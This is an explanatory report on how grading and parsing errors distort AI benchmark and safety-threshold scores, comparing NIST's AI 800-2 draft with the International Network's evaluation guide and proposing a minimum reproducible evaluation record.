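Some safety decisions depend on whether a score crosses a threshold. For example, a developer might add safeguards to any model that answers at least 50% of a dangerous-capability test correctly. If a model gets 52% right but the parser misses 6% of its correct answers, the reported score is 48.9% and the developer doesn't add the safeguards. The same fault would lower a score of 80% to 75.2%, which would not change the decision.

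Grading errors can lead to the opposite mistake, failing a model that should pass. Suppose the limit for harmful replies is 12%. The model from the earlier example has a true rate of 6.7%, so it should pass. It does with the grader that reports 10.0%, but it fails with the one that reports 15.7%.

Scores sometimes fall near safety thresholds. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, on a test that Anthropic considered saturated. The helpful-only Opus 5 stayed well below the ability needed to run an influence operation by itself. A modest harness error could therefore affect the conclusion about Mythos 5.1, but probably not the one about Opus 5.

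The measured rate of harmful replies can depend on the rating at which a reply counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one grader rated each reply from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, but 1.3% when only 5s did. With another grader, which rated replies from 0 to 10, the rate varied much less across thresholds, from 5.6% to 6.2%, because most of the ratings were close to 0 or 10.

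A badly placed cutoff can also hide a model's ability to distinguish safe scenes from unsafe ones. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) compared pairs of scenes in which the same request is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher danger score in 88% of 600 pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. Someone who looked only at the labels would conclude that the model usually could not tell the scenes apart.

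A reliability test needs a more accurate harness when the system will act without supervision. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If a hospital allowed an unsupervised system to be wrong in 1% of cases, and a system met that limit exactly, a parser that marked 1% of its correct answers wrong would raise its measured error rate to about 2%.

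## What should a reproducible evaluation report contain?

What a tester needs to store depends on whether other people should be able to repeat the run, recompute the score from the same replies, or check whether the conclusion holds in different software. For example, if a hospital reads that an unsupervised system has an error rate of 2%, it needs the system's saved replies to find out whether the parser caused half of those errors.

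### Three ways to check a score

Repeating a run means sending the same questions to the same model with everything else that affects the score unchanged. For an open model, the tester needs the same weights, images, settings, and versions of the harness and its libraries. For an online model, the company must also keep serving the same model with the same image limits, which the tester can't control.

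Even with greedy decoding, some replies may differ between runs, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guide. Suppose 5% of the answers on a 1,000-question test change at random between two runs. The standard error of the difference in score is √(0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between the original score and the rerun would not be evidence of a mistake.

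Recomputing a score without running the model again requires the complete stored replies, the answer key and the code for the parser, the fallback and the metric. Ordinary code with a fixed random seed should give exactly the same score, so any difference means that the code or the key has changed. If a model grader did the scoring, the record also has to include its verdicts, or someone has to run the grader again.

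Evaluators can test a conclusion by changing the harness and checking whether the conclusion still holds, even if the scores differ. For example, if model A leads model B by 12 points in one toolkit and by 9 in another, both results support the claim that A is better. This test requires a clearly stated conclusion, access to both models and at least two sensible harnesses.

A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. Rerunning MMAD's official code on Pixtral's stored replies gives 65.6% again because the code repeats the same faulty matching, so the problem shows up only under a different scoring rule.

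### What went wrong in a rerun of HELM

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) repeated published runs of three text models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM, then compared the scores question by question with HELM's records.

On the Entity Matching benchmark, the published run and the new run had no questions in common. Both used the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the dataset's rows, so the harness picked different examples. On a reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's published replies were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored slightly above zero. On WikiFact, about 92% of the question scores agreed, which is consistent with random sampling.

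If the replies are blank, a score of zero on a hard test looks like the result of a weak model, and only the stored replies show that the model's text never reached the scorer. But Batzner and colleagues could not always find the cause of a difference in scores, because the original records lacked details of how the software had run the models.

The comparison depended on a common format, the Every Eval Ever schema, which stores each run as one structured text file with four parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores with a definition of each metric. An optional second file holds the prompt, reply, reference answer and score for every question. Unknown settings stay blank instead of being filled in with a default.

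A report should define its metrics because one name can cover several calculations. Perplexity, for example, is the exponential of a model's average loss per unit of text, and the unit can be a token or a word. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the WikiText dataset is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the total loss is identical.

The schema also keeps conflicting results, so both MMLU scores for LLaMA from the 2023 dispute, 63.7% and 48.8%, can be valid records, each listed with its harness. The schema is less complete for image benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues describe its multimodal support as partial, and they wrote converters for three harnesses, but not for VLMEvalKit or LMMs-Eval.

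### What NIST and the International Network recommend

Two official guides cover many of the same topics. The US draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, came out on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and adoption is voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

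The International Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, finished its own guide in July 2026. Its members are nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the Network's first. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of capability.

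The table compares the main recommendations. Those for NIST follow the account in Princeton University's comment on the draft.

| Subject | NIST draft | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Document the format and test how sensitive the score is to it | Record every change to a prompt, the reason and the effect; tune on separate questions |
| Settings | Document them, including the number of trials per question | Document sampling, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards |
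| Scoring | Look for bugs and report statistical uncertainty | Use the same criteria and grader for every model; check model graders against people |
| Disclosure | Share the details and consider giving results for each question; qualify the claims | Keep full logs from the model and the grader, with model and code versions |

The Network asks evaluators to keep their logs, which does not require publishing them. NIST's draft also includes releasing transcripts, but only as an "emerging practice". The agreement between the two guides is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because the Network built on NIST's draft and CAISI hosted the Network's members for talks in December 2025 (NIST, 2026).

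The Princeton researchers think NIST's draft calls for too little repetition. The draft treats the number of trials as a balance between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers routinely run every task five times. Two systems can both succeed 70% of the time, but one may fail on the same tasks in every run while the other fails on different ones. A developer can work around the first system's failures much more easily, but can't distinguish the two systems from a single run.

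The Network's rule that every model be scored the same way is sound but doesn't guarantee fair treatment. In Hasan and Lwowski's audit, ScienceQA's parser applied one rule to all five models and discarded hundreds of Llama's clear answers because of a pair of brackets. The Network tells evaluators to look for formatting errors in transcripts, but it doesn't ask them to report how often the parser failed or what the fallback did.

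The Network's guide excludes refusal testing and other tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. NIST covers studies of this last kind in a separate draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is open for comment until February 22.

These guides are advice, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Network cites in a footnote, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. As the Network summarises it, this requirement is a general principle that doesn't specify what to record. A developer could log prompts and settings thoroughly but leave out the image size, without which no one could repeat the test.

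### Images and NIST's tests on withheld data

The Network's guide doesn't mention images, and neither does NIST's description of the subject of AI 800-2, which is language models and AI agents. General advice such as "record all relevant settings" applies to vision-language models, but a tester who follows it could easily forget that the harness or the service resized the photos. NIST (2026) does include multimodal models in its TEVV-Athlon framework, a broader method for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, announced in August.

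NIST also has a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that starts with vision-language models. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that AITE would grade models on data that only the programme holds. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this is meant to prevent models from being exposed to the test data in advance, as can happen with a public benchmark.

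Withholding test data prevents a model from scoring well by training on the answers. Harness effects remain, so a parser that misreads one model's style will still lower that model's rank. Outsiders also can't repeat a run on questions they don't have. NIST could make up for much of this by publishing the prompt template, the image settings, the scoring code and each model's non-compliance rate, none of which would reveal a question.

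### How much do published results leave out?

By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, in 31 source formats. Giving each format equal weight, Batzner and colleagues found the model's name in 100% of records, but the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and the token limit in only 23%. The platform that ran the model appeared in 27%. With every result weighted equally instead, the platform was missing or unknown in 98%.

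*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh et al., 2026) presents a public tool, built on this database, that flags missing information in each result. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields the tool requires as a minimum for a rerun. For an ordinary benchmark, those fields are just the temperature and the token limit. The tool doesn't require the random seed or the hardware, so even the remaining 3.5% may not be reproducible.

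In other ways, the figure may overstate the problem. The tool counts only settings recorded in the database, and others may be in a paper or code repository behind the leaderboard. A missing temperature setting also matters less for some models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default temperature of 1.

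Developers' reports were less complete than independent ones. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, developers filled in none of the fields needed for a rerun, while independent testers filled in 16.6%. For 98.2% of all pairs, the scores come from only one party, so a reader can't see whether a second tester would agree. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

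Benchmark papers have similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored eight papers on agent benchmarks for how fully they described the harness. Seven got half marks and one got none. The papers usually described the tools, but none identified the exact software environment by its digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Most papers gave the temperature but not the seed, the token limit or the date of the run.

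### A minimum evaluation record

The table lists what a tester would need to store for an image benchmark so that others can make all three checks. Items marked "Inferred" follow from the experiments in earlier sections or from the HELM rerun, and neither official guide specifically calls for them.

| Item | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The benchmark's version and the identity of every question used | Inferred |
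| Prompt | The full text sent, including any system prompt | The Network |
| Image | The file as sent, or its digest; its size in pixels; the number of image tokens; for video, the frames used | Inferred |
| Model | Version, provider, any compression of the weights, and date of the run | The Network; for the date, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* |
| Code | The exact version of the harness and of its main libraries | The Network for the harness; libraries inferred |
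| Decoding | Sampling settings, seed, token limit, stop sequences and reasoning effort | The Network and Berriche and colleagues |
| Replies | The complete text, and why each reply ended | The Network for the text; reason inferred |
| Parser | Which part of the reply it searches, and which match it keeps | Inferred |
| Fallback | What happens to an unreadable reply, and whether the question still counts in the average | Berriche and colleagues |
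| Non-compliance rate | A separate figure for each model, benchmark and prompt | Inferred |
| Error counts | Blank replies, replies cut off at the limit, and service errors | Inferred |
| Second score | The same replies scored under at least one other rule | Inferred |
| Other layouts | Scores with several prompt layouts, on a sample if necessary | NIST's draft for sensitivity tests; image benchmarks inferred |
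| Safeguards | Whether they were on | The Network |
| Refusals | Counts of refusals and of provider blocks, and how the code scored each | Inferred |
| Grader | Its version, instructions and verdicts, and its accuracy against human labels for each model | The Network; separate accuracy for each model inferred |

For the dog photograph from the first section, the entry for a single reply might look like this:

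```
question         dog-001, benchmark version 1.2
image in file    800 × 600 pixels
image as sent    1176 × 868 pixels, 1,302 image tokens
decoding         greedy, at most 512 new tokens
reply            "This is a golden retriever."
reply ended      model finished
parser           no option found
official rule    random pick: B, wrong
abstention       wrong
model grader     A, correct
```

The reply is invented, but the image size is what VLMEvalKit's minimum for the Qwen-VL series would produce, at one token per 28×28-pixel square. Anyone with this entry can see that the parser caused the error and mark the reply correct without running the model.

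With an online service, the tester can store the image only as the harness sent it. The token count returned by the service is a useful clue to how it processes the image after that. If the same photo uses 1,120 tokens in March and 2,240 in June, the company has probably changed its image limits.

The second score should show how much the fallback matters. The simplest choice is to report two extremes, one that counts every unreadable reply as wrong and one that counts every unreadable reply as right:

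lowest score = readable and correct replies / all questions

highest score = (readable and correct replies + unreadable replies) / all questions

For Pixtral on MMAD, these figures are 44.4% and 73.7%. That range is too wide for a reader to rely on the published 65.6%. If the non-compliance rate were 0.1%, the two figures would be almost identical. The range doesn't account for replies that the parser misread, so a tester still needs to read a sample of the replies.

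A report should state how many replies its code couldn't score, as well as its rules for handling them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is more open than most studies about these replies. When a reply had reached the length limit but seemed to be heading towards an answer, the researchers collected new replies until fewer than 10% for that model and benchmark were unscorable. They dropped a score if more than 75% remained unscorable. Under these rules, a score based on only a third of the questions could have stayed in the analysis, so a reader would also need the final rate for each score.

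Safety tests need extra detail because a single total can combine different outcomes. A tester who reports "95% safe" should say how many of those replies were refusals, how many were harmless answers, and how many were blank or blocked by the provider. The tester should also report the grader's accuracy and the number of human labels used to measure it.

### Should every model get the same prompt?

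Because a shared prompt can understate a model's ability and a custom one can overstate it, the Network recommends scoring all models the same way and choosing how far prompts may vary based on the purpose of the test. To find the most a model can do, a tester should look for a prompt that works well on it, because a poor prompt shows little about the model's ability.

Publishing two scores for each model, one with a common prompt and one with the developer's recommended prompt, would show readers how much of a lead came from the prompt. If model A leads model B under both, the choice of prompt doesn't affect the conclusion. If A leads only with its recommended prompt, the tester should say so.

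Tuning also requires questions that are kept out of the final score. The Network suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning the prompt on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On a typical image benchmark, this split makes the final score much less precise. An accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions and 2.9 points on 250. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning questions matters more than their share. Choosing between a few layouts to avoid unreadable replies should take far fewer than 700 questions.

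### Which of these items cost money?

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call this conservative because it excludes reasoning models, repeated runs and failed attempts. A small laboratory can't be expected to run every model in every harness, and the Network acknowledges that it doesn't know which of its recommendations evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

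Most of the record requires no new replies from the model, because the harness already has the prompts, images, settings and replies and only has to save them. Testers can then calculate the non-compliance rate, the error counts and the scores under other rules from the saved files in minutes. Berriche and colleagues recommend stating which analyses need only rescoring and which need the model to run again. A commercial model grader costs money each time, but Lee and colleagues estimate that a small one can grade eight image benchmarks for a few dollars.

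Testing other layouts requires new replies, but a sample of the questions is often enough. Running four layouts on 250 questions takes 1,000 replies, the same as one run of a 1,000-question test. If 10% of the answers change between two layouts, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 / 250), or about 2 points. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a layout that lowers a model's score by 10 points, but too small to measure a change of one point. The largest harness effects come from outright failures, so such a sample would catch many of the worst ones.

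The evaluators' time is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. Ghosh and colleagues point out that forms filled in by hand have seldom been widely adopted. The toolkit should therefore record this information automatically. VLMEvalKit already saves replies and graded results, so its developers would mainly have to add the images as sent to the model, the parser's decisions and the reason each reply ended.

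### When the questions are too dangerous to publish

A virology test can't be fully open, because its questions and the best replies could help someone cause harm. Secrecy also protects harmless benchmarks. The Network advises keeping questions or answers private where possible, so that future models can't train on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), accepts that disclosure will vary between evaluators but argues that all should share enough for people to interpret the results accurately.

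The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation. Their own example supports this, because transcripts from a customer-service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the accuracy scores had hidden. But transcripts about viruses may not be safe to publish, as those about refunds are.

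When a test covers dangerous material, evaluators can publish only part of the record. The scoring code, image settings, token limits, error counts and non-compliance rates contain no hazardous information, so developers can publish them. They can send the questions, images and replies in confidence to a government institute or an outside auditor, who can recompute the score, try a second scoring rule and read the replies that the parser rejected. A published cryptographic hash of each file would let the recipient confirm that nobody had altered it since the test.

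The public then has to trust the auditor, and an auditor the developer chose and pays may be reluctant to report an awkward result. Still, confidential rescoring would catch the kind of error that matters most near a safety threshold. If a parser missed 6% of a model's correct answers on a virology test, the auditor could publish that figure and the corrected score without releasing the questions.
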